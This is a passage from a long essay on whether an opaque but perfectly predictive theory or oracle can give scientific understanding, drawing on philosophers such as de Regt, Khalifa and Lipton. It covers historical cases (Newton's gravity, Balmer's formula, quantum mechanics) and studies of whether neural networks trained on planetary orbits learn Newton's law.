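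De Regt thinks science needs intelligible theories because applying a theory takes skill. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity?* (De Haro and de Regt 2018) points out that physicists have to construct a model of the atom to get from quantum mechanics to true statements about real hydrogen atoms, and so have to choose what to idealize and approximate. No algorithm makes these choices. Physicists learn to make them in training, and can do so only if they have a feel for how the theory works. Intelligibility therefore depends on the scientists as well as on the theory, and it can change as their skills change.

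Scientists can get this feel in more than one way. Some astrophysicists picture a star evolving and "see" what a model implies, while others prefer a long derivation. De Regt and colleagues describe a simulation by Price and colleagues (2024) of a massive black hole tearing a star apart. Astronomers had detected visible and ultraviolet light from such events and wanted to know what caused it. In the simulation, a bubble of gas formed around the wrecked star, and the bubble's surface was at the right temperature to give off this light. On de Regt's theory, astrophysicists understand the light if they can trace how the black hole's gravity and the behaviour of the gas lead to the bubble. If they had only run the program and noticed that its output matched the observations, they would understand no more than the oracle's users do.

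The criterion of intelligibility is sufficient but not necessary, and De Regt and colleagues expect other tests to suit other sciences. A theory that fails this test may therefore still be intelligible in some other way, and an opaque theory might be too, if it has some content to work with. The oracle's users, however, have neither a theory nor an explanation, so they fail the criterion for understanding a phenomenon whatever intelligibility turns out to be.

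Khalifa's review raises the opposite worry, that the two criteria are too easy to meet. A just-so story, made up to fit the facts, can be consistent, agree with the observations and be easy to reason with. It would then seem to provide understanding even if none of it were true. In *Scientific understanding*, De Regt (2015) accepts that understanding does not require truth. He identifies it with the skill of using a theory to predict how something will behave, and argues that scientists often exercise this skill with highly unrealistic models. A user of the oracle has perfect predictions but lacks the skill of producing them.

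### Knowledge, ability and truth

Other philosophers think that the user lacks knowledge. Peter Lipton argued in 2004 that people who understand an event know more about it, because they also know what caused it, and that understanding is not a higher kind of knowledge. In Khalifa's own theory, from *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), understanding comes in degrees. People minimally understand why something happens if they believe an explanation that is at least roughly correct. They understand it better as they grasp more of the relevant explanations and the connections between them, and as their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge, which rests on comparing rival explanations against the evidence. The oracle's user knows that the pressure in the can will rise by 20% but has no explanation to believe, and so lacks even minimal understanding.

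Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that a person who understands something has a set of abilities. Someone who understands why pressure rose in the heated can is able to follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the rise in pressure from the heating, and find the explanation when they know only that the pressure rose. They can also do this for similar cases, such as a car tyre on a hot road. A user could ask the oracle about the tyre and get the right answer, but would have to ask again about a football left in the sun.

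These two views have moved closer together. Kitajima reports that Khalifa, after an exchange with de Regt, accepted that "explanatory knowledge requires explanatory abilities". On either view, the oracle's user lacks understanding, because the device supplies neither an explanation nor the ability to work with one.

In *Beyond Explanation* (2020), Finnur Dellsén argues that people can understand a phenomenon without having an explanation of it. They understand it when they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it depends on other things and how other things depend on it. A mechanic who knows that the pressure in the can depends on the temperature, volume and amount of gas, but not on the can's colour, already has a modest model of this kind. The oracle does not provide such a model, though a patient user might be able to build one from its answers.

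All the oracle's predictions are true, whereas the physicist's picture of the gas is partly false. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but real molecules take up room and do attract. Catherine Elgin argues that a falsehood like this can improve understanding because it highlights a feature that real gases share and omits what makes little difference. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, call the interpretation of this law arguably the front line of the debate over whether understanding requires truth. Elgin's opponents hold that a radical departure from the truth prevents understanding. They can say that physicists understand the gas through the true belief that the size and attraction of its molecules hardly matter at ordinary pressures. This fits how physicists use the law,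 since they know to stop relying on it when a gas is about to condense. But both sides can agree that a longer list of true predictions would not help the oracle's user understand the gas.

Lipton later argued that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. From Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards for a while. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery may come to see why, even if they cannot put it into words. Lipton took an explanation to be something a person can state, so he counted this as understanding without explanation. Strevens, who allows no understanding without explanation, could reply that the person has grasped the explanation and lacks only the words.

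Much of this dispute is about whether an explanation has to be in words. But the orrery also shows what the oracle lacks. Both predict where Mars will appear, and the orrery also lets its user watch the Earth overtake Mars from its inner orbit and see that this is when Mars seems to go backwards. If someone hid the orrery in a box and left only a dial showing the position of Mars, it would predict just as well, and its user would learn nothing about why Mars seems to go backwards.

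### An oracle that also answers "what if"

Deutsch's oracle can already answer many questions about what would happen if things were different, because its users can ask about experiments they never intend to perform. Suppose it could also answer questions that no experiment could settle, such as how the planets would move if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. On Woodward's account, an explanation consists of information about what would happen if things were different, and this oracle could supply as much of that information as anyone wanted. That makes it much harder to say what its user lacks.

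Suppose the user asks about a ten-litre can that holds four grams of helium at 300 kelvin, and then changes one thing at a time:

| The can | Pressure (bar) |
|---|---|
| As described | 2.5 |
| At 600 kelvin | 5.0 |
| With half the volume | 5.0 |
| With twice as much helium | 5.0 |
| With the same number of argon atoms instead of helium | 2.5 |

The user could guess from these five answers that the pressure is proportional to the temperature and the amount of gas, is inversely proportional to the volume, and does not depend on which gas is in the can. By Dellsén's standard this is understanding, even though nobody explained anything. But the user had to notice the pattern, and the pattern was simple. If the pressure had depended on thirty quantities in no simple way, trying just two values of each in every combination would have taken more than a billion questions. The user would then have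 a table of answers too large to take in.

The oracle's answer that argon exerts the same pressure as helium is also puzzling, because an argon atom is ten times as heavy as a helium atom and might be expected to push harder on the walls. The molecular theory explains why the pressure is the same. At the same temperature, argon atoms move about 3.2 times more slowly than helium atoms. Because argon atoms are heavier, each one still hits the wall about 3.2 times harder, but the hits come 3.2 times less often, and the two effects cancel. A user could confirm this by asking the oracle how fast the atoms move and how often they hit the wall. But a user who had never thought of atoms could not ask, because the oracle only answers questions and users have to come up with the concepts themselves.

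*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* partly supports the idea that "what if" questions measure understanding. It holds that, other things being equal, people understand a phenomenon better the more circumstances they can predict and the more precise their predictions are. But someone may be able to predict how an object will behave without being able to make this knowledge explicit. Scientific understanding therefore also requires the ability to explain, which includes communicating what one understands to others. The oracle's user can pass on its answers but can't explain them.

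### An explanation taken on trust

Suppose the oracle also prints the correct explanation of everything it predicts. The user cannot follow the explanation but believes it, because the oracle has never been wrong. Is this enough for understanding?

People are often in this position. Wei mentions a child who learns from someone that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot say how. De Haro and de Regt describe a student who answers "Because of the greenhouse effect" when asked why global warming happens. The answer is correct, but the student may have no idea how the greenhouse effect warms anything, or what would follow from it in a particular case. They conclude that the student knows the cause without understanding why the warming happens.

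Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, quotes a common view of how knowledge differs from understanding. Experts can easily pass on knowledge by telling people things, but to understand something, people have to grasp for themselves how several pieces of information connect. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* likewise treats the step from having an explanation to understanding the phenomenon as a cognitive achievement in its own right. On these views, someone could read a correct printout from the oracle and still not understand the phenomenon.

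Khalifa's theory requires less. The user has minimal understanding just by believing a correct explanation. Wei's logic has a similar first level, on which a person has only an explanation. On the second level, which represents ordinary understanding, the person also has an explanation of why the first one works. The student would reach this level by learning that carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off. Hills and de Regt would say that the student did not understand the warming until then. Whether we call the first level "minimal understanding" or "no understanding" matters little, as long as nobody mistakes it for what a climate scientist has.

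An explanation can be useful even when it is taken on trust. If a family is told that the wiring caused the fire, they can call an electrician and keep their candles. But they can do this only because they know what wiring is and who repairs it. If the oracle explained the fire by a quantity that nobody could measure or picture, the family would have a true explanation but wouldn't know how to act on it.

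Unlike someone who trusts an opaque theory, the student can also reach a person who understands the greenhouse effect, by asking a teacher who can ask a climate scientist. Most of us rely on others like this for most of what we know about science. We couldn't do so with an opaque theory, because the chain of questions would end at a machine and nobody would understand any part of the theory.

### What people lose in practice

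Perfect predictions would spare scientists a great deal of work, but they would still have to decide what to ask. Deutsch imagines a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. It would be easy to test, but nobody will bother, because it doesn't explain how grass could cure a cold. There are infinitely many theories like this. An oracle would make each one easier to test, but scientists would still need a way to choose which ones to ask about, and at present they rely on explanations for that.

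It is not clear how a machine could take over this choice. Krenn and Champion describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders at the Max Planck Society helped judge how interesting AI-generated research ideas were. The project has collected over 4,000 ratings, but its researchers still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Programmers have given some game-playing systems a simple form of curiosity by rewarding them for actions whose consequences they predict badly. That would not work for an oracle, which would never receive a reward because it predicts everything perfectly.

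People who do not understand a result also have trouble extending it. Krenn and colleagues imagine that a computer discovers the best battery material yet. This could transform the industry, but chemists would have gained no understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without running the computation again. Otherwise, they would have to start a new search for every new kind of battery. *Technological Understanding* (2025) applies de Regt's theory to the people who design and use such products, whose skill also involves more than having a product that works.

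Krenn had met this difficulty in his own research. His programs designed quantum optics experiments that no physicist had thought of, and it usually took weeks to work out why a design worked. After reading de Regt, he and his colleagues built a program called Theseus, which draws each design as a graph and removes the parts the design does not need. One of its solutions showed how to entangle qubits, which are quantum systems with two levels, and produce a signal when the entanglement succeeds. The physicists immediately saw why it worked and extended it to systems with more than two levels. An oracle could have confirmed that the new designs would work only after the physicists had thought of them.

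The third loss is the ability to notice mistakes, which users still make even though the oracle does not. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 on a calculator and gets 3,990 will realize they pressed a wrong key if they know the answer should be about 400. De Regt requires this kind of rough recognition. A user who has no idea what to expect from an experiment will not notice that they have described it wrongly, and will trust a prediction that is correct for a different experiment.

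Unlike the oracle, real theories and AI systems make mistakes, which makes the lack of an explanation a greater loss. Deutsch compares two identical forecasts of wind for tomorrow, one based on a nearby area of high pressure and the other on a distant hurricane. Anyone who knows the reasons will take more precautions against the hurricane. Knowing the reasons behind a theory also helps people see where it will fail, which a record of successful predictions does not show. Physicists who know that the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and their attraction can expect it to fail when the gas is very dense or very cold, even if they have never tested it there.

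Machines could reduce all these losses if they learned to choose the questions, extend the results and watch for errors themselves. Krenn and Champion want to build artificial scientists that could do this kind of work. If they succeed, Deutsch's spaceship will become a weak argument against relying on oracles, because a machine could design the ship, find out why it explodes and correct the fault. People could then fly in it without understanding how it works, as most airline passengers do now. A physicist who was still dissatisfied could object only that nobody understood the science, since it would be no less useful.

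## Newton's gravity, Balmer's formula and quantum mechanics

Physicists worked with Isaac Newton's law of gravity (1687), Johann Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen (1885) and quantum mechanics (1925) before anyone could say why they were correct. All three lacked something that physicists expected from an explanation. If physicists become satisfied with a theory as it grows familiar, they would eventually stop complaining about an opaque one from a machine. But they could read, teach and argue about the three older theories, which they could not do with an opaque one, so perhaps it would never satisfy them.

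### Attraction across empty space

Newton's law holds that any two bodies attract each other with a force F that depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between their centres. In modern notation, with G a constant of nature,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so under Newton's inverse-square law its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller. A dropped stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon should therefore fall about 1.4 millimetres away from a straight line each second, which matches the value calculated from the size of its orbit and the length of the month.

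Newton's leading critics accepted much of his mathematics but objected to the idea of attraction. Most natural philosophers agreed with René Descartes that one body can change another's motion only by touching it, and Descartes had attributed the planets' orbits to a whirling fluid. In Newton's theory, however, the Sun pulls on Saturn across more than a billion kilometres of empty space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophy* reports that the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens and the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both rejected such action at a distance in the strongest terms. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* compares such action to a shut door suddenly opening when no person, animal or wind has moved it.

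Leibniz held that we should be able to explain a thing's properties by its nature. A moving ball takes up room, so it pushes whatever is in its way. Nothing in its nature explains why it would attract another ball far away. Saying that bodies attract each other because they have a power of attraction would be like saying, as in Molière's joke, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Leibniz called gravity an "occult quality", and in 1693 he wrote to Newton that a moving fluid must be carrying the planets around.

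Newton replied that such a fluid would disturb the planets and comets, whose motions were too regular for that. He added that he would not object if someone explained gravity by a subtle matter that did not disturb them. In the 1713 edition of his *Principia*, he admitted that he had been unable to find the reason for gravity's properties, and wrote "I do not feign hypotheses". Elsewhere he speculated that an ether of varying density might cause gravity, but he refused to treat this as established.

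Newton seems to have privately shared some of his critics' discomfort. In *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley* (February 1693, transcribed by the Newton Project in 2007), he tells the theologian that gravity acting through a vacuum, with nothing to convey it, is "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He says that some agent must cause gravity, but leaves his readers to consider whether it is material. Scholars still dispute whether he was rejecting all action at a distance or only the view that matter has this power by its own nature.

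Newton's best argument against Leibniz was published only after his death. Mechanical explanations rely on the hardness, extension and inertia of bodies, which nobody had explained mechanically either. If gravity was an occult quality because it lacked a mechanical explanation, then so were they. Leibniz could answer that we understand extension without an explanation but do not understand attraction. Both men therefore had to stop explaining somewhere, and they disagreed about where that was acceptable. The philosopher John Locke had written that bodies act only by impact, but he decided that Newton had proved him wrong. He accepted that attraction was real, though he still found it inconceivable.

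Later physicists were more comfortable with action at a distance. In *Ether and the Theory of Relativity*, a lecture given at Leiden in 1920, Einstein (1922) says that speculation about an ether did not at first improve the theory of gravitation, so physicists came to treat Newton's law as an axiom that needed no further explanation. He adds that most of Newton's followers even treated contact as a force acting at a very small distance. In 1847 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that nature would be completely comprehensible only if physicists could reduce everything to attractions and repulsions that depend on distance, the kind of force Leibniz had used as an example of the unintelligible.

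A similar change followed James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism. Maxwell and his followers tried to explain electric and magnetic fields by mechanical processes in an ether, but Einstein recalls that "the laws were clear and simple, the mechanical interpretations clumsy and contradictory". Physicists gradually got used to treating the fields as fundamental. These changes support de Regt's view that intelligibility is "a context-dependent value", quoted in *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy*.

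But physicists did not stay content with action at a distance. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the condition of space at each place depends on the matter there and on the condition of neighbouring places, so the Sun's influence travels to Saturn step by step. Physicists had become satisfied with Newton's law before anyone found this explanation. Huygens and Leibniz were right that the law left something to explain, though they wrongly expected the explanation to involve a fluid.

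### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen glows when an electric current passes through it, and a prism separates the light into a few sharp lines of colour. Balmer taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel. He looked for a pattern in the wavelengths of four of these lines, which the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured, and found that one formula gives them all:

λ = 364.5 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 3, the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 656.1 nanometres, which is red. For n = 4, the fraction is 16/12 and the wavelength is 486.0 nanometres, which is blue-green.

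| n | Balmer's formula (nm) | Ångström's measurement (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.1 | 656.2 |
| 4 | 486.0 | 486.1 |
| 5 | 433.9 | 434.0 |
| 6 | 410.1 | 410.1 |

With Balmer's more exact constant, 364.56, the formula agrees with all four measurements to within about 0.01 nanometres. It also gives a fifth line at about 397 nanometres. Balmer did not know of this line, but a colleague told him that astronomers had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet.

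The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg soon put the formula in a more useful form:

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²)

R is 4 divided by 364.5 nanometres, or about 0.01097 per nanometre. In this form, each line comes from the difference between two terms of the same kind, which suggests trying other numbers in place of the 2. With a 3, the formula gives a set of infrared lines starting at 1,875 nanometres, some of which Friedrich Paschen found in 1908.

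Physicists therefore had a short formula that fitted old measurements and predicted new ones. But they did not know what n represented, why it had to be a whole number, or why the constant was 364.5. On Woodward's account, an explanation must also let them work out what would happen if they changed the atom. The formula did not let them do this because it has no term for any part of an atom.

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr supplied the missing parts. In his model, a hydrogen atom is an electron circling a much heavier nucleus, held there by electrical attraction. Bohr assumed that the electron can occupy only certain orbits. If its mass is m, its speed v and the radius of its orbit r, then mvr must be a whole number n times h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. Combining this rule with the ordinary law of electrical attraction gives the energy of each orbit, in electronvolts (eV),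 a unit that suits atoms:

Eₙ = −13.6 eV/n²

When the electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one, the atom gives off the difference in energy as light. A drop from orbit 3 to orbit 2 releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 eV. Light of that energy has a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is Balmer's red line.

Now n had a meaning, because it numbered the orbits. The 4 in Balmer's formula was the square of 2, the number of the orbit in which the electron ended up. Bohr could also calculate R from the electron's mass, its charge and Planck's constant, all of which other experiments had measured. His result was within about 6% of the measured value. With modern figures, the calculation gives 364.5 nanometres for Balmer's constant.

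The model also applied to a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus with twice the charge of hydrogen's, so the energies should be four times as large. Bohr concluded that some lines astronomers had attributed to hydrogen came from helium. The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the ratio was 4.0016, not 4. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves a little, and that helium's moves less because it is heavier. When he included this motion in the calculation, he got a ratio of 4.0016.

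Bohr's model also had a gap. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus almost at once. Bohr simply assumed that this did not happen in the permitted orbits. Quantum mechanics later did away with the orbits.

### A theory without an agreed picture

Werner Heisenberg, a German physicist, built the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925 by dropping the idea that electrons follow orbits. Nobody had observed an electron's path in an atom, so he used only quantities that experimenters could in principle observe, such as the frequency and brightness of spectral lines. He arranged them in tables of numbers with unusual rules of multiplication. Wolfgang Pauli derived Balmer's formula from the theory within months, but the theory gave no picture of what the electron was doing.

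Erwin Schrödinger published a second version in 1926 that treated the electron as a wave. A guitar string can vibrate in one, two or three sections, but not in two and a half, and the whole numbers in Balmer's formula arise from Schrödinger's waves in a similar way. Schrödinger wrote that Heisenberg's theory had discouraged, if not repelled, him, because its algebra was so difficult and it could not be pictured. Heisenberg told Pauli that the more he thought about the physical side of Schrödinger's theory, the more repulsive he found it. Yet Schrödinger argued that year that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so the remaining dispute was about whether a theory of atoms had to be picturable, rather than which theory predicted better.

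Most physicists preferred to calculate with Schrödinger's equation, because they already knew how to solve equations for waves. The equation was less successful as a way to picture electrons. One electron's wave can spread through ordinary space, but the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, and the wave for a carbon atom's six electrons needs eighteen. In 1927 Heisenberg proposed a different standard. He wrote that physicists understand a theory intuitively if they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and know that it contains no contradictions. De Regt's criterion of intelligibility closely resembles Heisenberg's standard.

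By that standard, quantum mechanics is intelligible. Suppose an electron is trapped in a box of length L. Its lowest energy is h²/(8mL²), so halving the length quadruples it. A physicist can tell without calculating that the energy must go up, because a wave has to be shorter to fit in a smaller box, and a shorter wave means a faster electron. This is also why the smaller of two tiny semiconductor crystals glows bluer. A physicist can reason this way without deciding what the wave is.

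Some teachers advised students not to ask what quantum mechanics means. Mermin (2004), in *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, remembers that when he asked as a graduate student at Harvard, his professors told him he would never get a PhD if he let such frivolities distract him. In 1989 he wrote that if he had to sum up in one sentence what the Copenhagen interpretation meant to him, it would be "Shut up and calculate!" This interpretation combines ideas of Bohr and Heisenberg and holds that a particle has no definite properties until someone measures them. Many people now attribute the phrase to Richard Feynman. Mermin asked readers for evidence and reports in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect* that he received more than 40 e-mails, but nobody could cite an instance of Feynman using it.

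In 2025, a century after Heisenberg's paper, the journal Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask what they thought quantum mechanics meant. It also invited people at a centenary meeting on the island of Heligoland. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who responded. They chose these interpretations:

| Interpretation | Share |
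|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic: the theory describes information, not reality | 17% |
| Many worlds: every possible outcome happens in some world | 15% |
| Pilot wave: a wave guides particles along definite paths | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse: quantum states sometimes become definite by themselves | 4% |
| Relational: quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |
| No need for an interpretation | 2% |

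Only 24% of respondents to Nature's survey were confident that their chosen interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct. When asked about the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, 47% called it a tool for prediction, 36% thought it represented reality at least partly, and 8% thought it described our beliefs. Nature also asked whether an unobserved electron fired at a screen with two slits goes through both. *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of the Nature article, reports that 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% said the question was meaningless.

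Of the respondents, 86% thought it was worth trying to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way, the closest they came to agreement on any question. This figure may be too high, because no more than about 7% of the researchers whom Nature e-mailed replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to do so. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) similarly suggests that the survey may have missed physicists who prefer to "shut up and calculate".

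### Would physicists get used to an opaque theory?

Newton's law of gravity is the best evidence that familiarity brings satisfaction. Physicists in 1847 knew no more than Leibniz about what causes gravity, yet they no longer found attraction strange. Readability cannot explain the change, because Leibniz could read the law as well as they could and even called Newton's result a "beautiful discovery".

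But Newton's successors were familiar with more than the law's correct predictions, because they had spent their careers deciding which bodies mattered in a problem, estimating forces and finding out why an answer was wrong. The law also covered the tides, comets and the shape of the Earth. This breadth may have satisfied them as much as habit did, since on Friedman's account a law explains by reducing the number of facts we have to accept.

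Familiarity did not have the same effect with Balmer's formula. Physicists used it for 28 years but went on treating it as a puzzle, even though anyone who could work with fractions could read it. One could object that 28 years is too short, or that the formula covered too little for anyone to treat it as an axiom. Even so, the case shows that people can read and teach a correct formula without being satisfied by it, though readability may still be necessary for satisfaction.

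Balmer's formula was still very useful to Bohr, who later said that the whole matter became clear to him as soon as he saw it. In Rydberg's form, the formula is a difference between two terms, which Bohr could recognize as a difference between two energies. If a neural network had predicted the same wavelengths, physicists would have had only the numbers, and someone would first have had to find a simple rule behind them, as Balmer did.

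Physicists have had a century to get used to quantum mechanics, and they still disagree about what it means. If familiarity settled such questions, each generation should find the theory less troubling than the last. CERN Courier reports that the survey's respondents held a wide range of views at every career stage. The survey covers only one point in time, and physicists can disagree about interpretation without being dissatisfied, but many plainly are dissatisfied. Carlton Caves, who moderated a panel at the Heligoland meeting, called it "just embarrassing" that physicists had no story to tell people about what reality is. The philosopher Elise Crull disagreed, saying the debate was leading to progress and creativity.

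The interpretation physicists choose seems to depend partly on how they use quantum mechanics. Almost half of the experimental physicists chose the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with 33% of theorists and 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory. Carlo Rovelli, who proposed the relational interpretation, told Gibney that someone who uses quantum mechanics in the lab every day doesn't need to go beyond Copenhagen. So physicists may be content with a theory for one purpose but not for another.

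Physicists still disagree about whether to accept action at a distance, more than three centuries after it was raised as an objection to Newton's gravity. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are, and 39% of respondents thought that this involved real action at a distance. Renato Renner, a physicist at ETH Zurich, said that this should worry every serious physicist if the respondents meant an influence faster than light. Some may have meant only that a measurement instantly changes what we know about the other particle.

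None of the three cases is a precedent for a theory whose content nobody can read. Physicists could become familiar with such a theory's outputs and learn to trust them, as sailors trust a tide table. But they could not practise reasoning with the theory, as Newton's successors did with his law and physicists do with an electron in a box, so they would not gain the kind of familiarity that made gravity acceptable.

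A theory that physicists could state but found bizarre would be different. Leibniz thought gravitational attraction was unintelligible because nothing touched the planets, and Schrödinger disliked Heisenberg's theory because he could not picture it. Students now learn both theories. If a machine produced a theory whose strange concepts students could learn to use, its first readers might be wrong to call it unintelligible, and their successors might judge the next theory by it. But Newton's gravity, Balmer's formula and quantum mechanics are three famous successes, and they don't show that every theory people find strange will eventually make sense to them.

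## Neural networks trained on planetary orbits

Several groups have trained neural networks on planetary orbits to see whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's law of gravity. Physicists already know the law, so they can check. With an opaque theory of something new, they would face what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that the model has captured whatever produces the phenomenon.

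In Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², the force falls with the square of the distance r.

### Two laws with the same orbit

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare this inverse-square law with one in which the pull grows in proportion to the distance, as if a spring joined the planet to its sun. In units where both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, a planet that starts at that distance, moving sideways at a speed of 1, follows the same circle at the same speed under both laws. Even a perfect, endless recording of this orbit would not reveal which law was true.

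The laws give different results at other distances. The table shows the pull and the length of the year for a planet on a circular orbit, both relative to the first planet.

| Distance | Pull, inverse-square | Pull, spring | Year, inverse-square | Year, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 5.2 | 0.037 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 1 |

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth. An astronomer who had watched only the Earth and adopted the spring law would expect Jupiter to orbit the Sun in one year, but it takes nearly twelve.

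Real orbits are not perfect circles, which makes the two laws slightly easier to tell apart, but *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) shows that they remain hard to distinguish on a nearly circular orbit. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only 1.7% either side of the average, so the two forces would never differ by more than about 5%. Yuan and Liu prove that, under fairly general conditions, a learner can recover the law to any accuracy if and only if, for every pair of rival laws, some available experiment separates them. If no experiment does, neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm will help.

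### Searching for a formula

Even a network that has the right law does not display it, because nobody can read a force law off millions of parameters. Researchers therefore use symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits some data or imitates a network. Suppose the force is 36 at a distance of 1, 9 at a distance of 2, and 4 at a distance of 3. A typical search runs like this:

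1. A researcher chooses the ingredients, such as r, constants, and the four operations of arithmetic.
2. The program combines them at random into formulas, such as 40 − 12r or 36/r.
3. It adjusts the constants in each formula to fit the data, then scores the formula for accuracy and length.
4. It drops most of the poor formulas and alters or combines the others, for instance by replacing the r in 36/r with r × r.
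5. After many rounds it lists the best formula of each length, and the researcher or a scoring rule picks one.

The formula 36/r² fits all three measurements. So does 85 − 60r + 11r², but at a distance of 6 the first gives 1 and the second gives 121. Choosing the shorter formula means choosing the first, but there is no guarantee that the shorter formula is correct.

The search takes a lot of computation, because ten symbols make ten billion strings of length ten, and most useful formulas need more than ten symbols. In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) reduced the search by first fitting a neural network to the data and using it to look for simplifications. For example, if moving two bodies by the same amount leaves the force between them unchanged, only the difference between their positions matters, and the program can replace two variables with one. The program found all 100 of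 the equations they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software had found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. A second version, described in *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), works much better on noisy data.

*Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the program to the Moon's orbit, notes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates.

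### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. Each had a sun and up to ten planets, and the training data listed their positions at regular intervals. The network learned to predict the next position in the list.

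The network predicted the planets' positions very well, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its R², a score on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had Newton's mechanics behind its predictions. Someone who knows the mechanics needs only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on it, so they gave the network a little extra training on forces. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's forces at the remaining points were poor. They next trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each, and used symbolic regression to find the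 law that its answers implied. They did this for five samples of systems, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Implied law of gravity |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. The formula search was not at fault, because it returned the inverse-square law all five times when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities. They conclude that the transformer relied on a collection of rules of thumb for particular cases.

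Nobody could work out a light planet's mass from its positions, because the mass hardly affects the orbit. But the transformer didn't have to, since Vafa and colleagues gave it two true forces from each test system. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network only had to get the dependence on distance right. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula was then F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

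*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the network to find out why it failed when it had to produce forces. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two, so the network had to learn from examples which places were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could not work out distances reliably enough to calculate the force, which depends on them.

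Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding random noise to make the networks robust. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse's dimensions less well.

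The reason lies in the arithmetic of motion. If a planet was at position x₀ and then at x₁, and a short time Δt passes between observations, its next position is approximately

x₂ = 2x₁ − x₀ + a(Δt)²

where a is its acceleration. A network that sees only x₀ and x₁ has to compute a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The networks that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, because a long record averages out the noise. If Liu and colleagues had chosen a network by accuracy alone, they would have chosen one that represented the force less well. They got the force by limiting the network to two positions, and they knew to do this because Newton's mechanics requires only two. They also kept the sun's mass the same throughout, so their networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They could find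 the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that the frequencies inside a predictive model follow Kepler's rule linking a planet's year to the size of its orbit, with an exponent of −1.4991 against the exact −1.5, but someone had to think of comparing the frequencies with that rule.

### Building in what Newton knew

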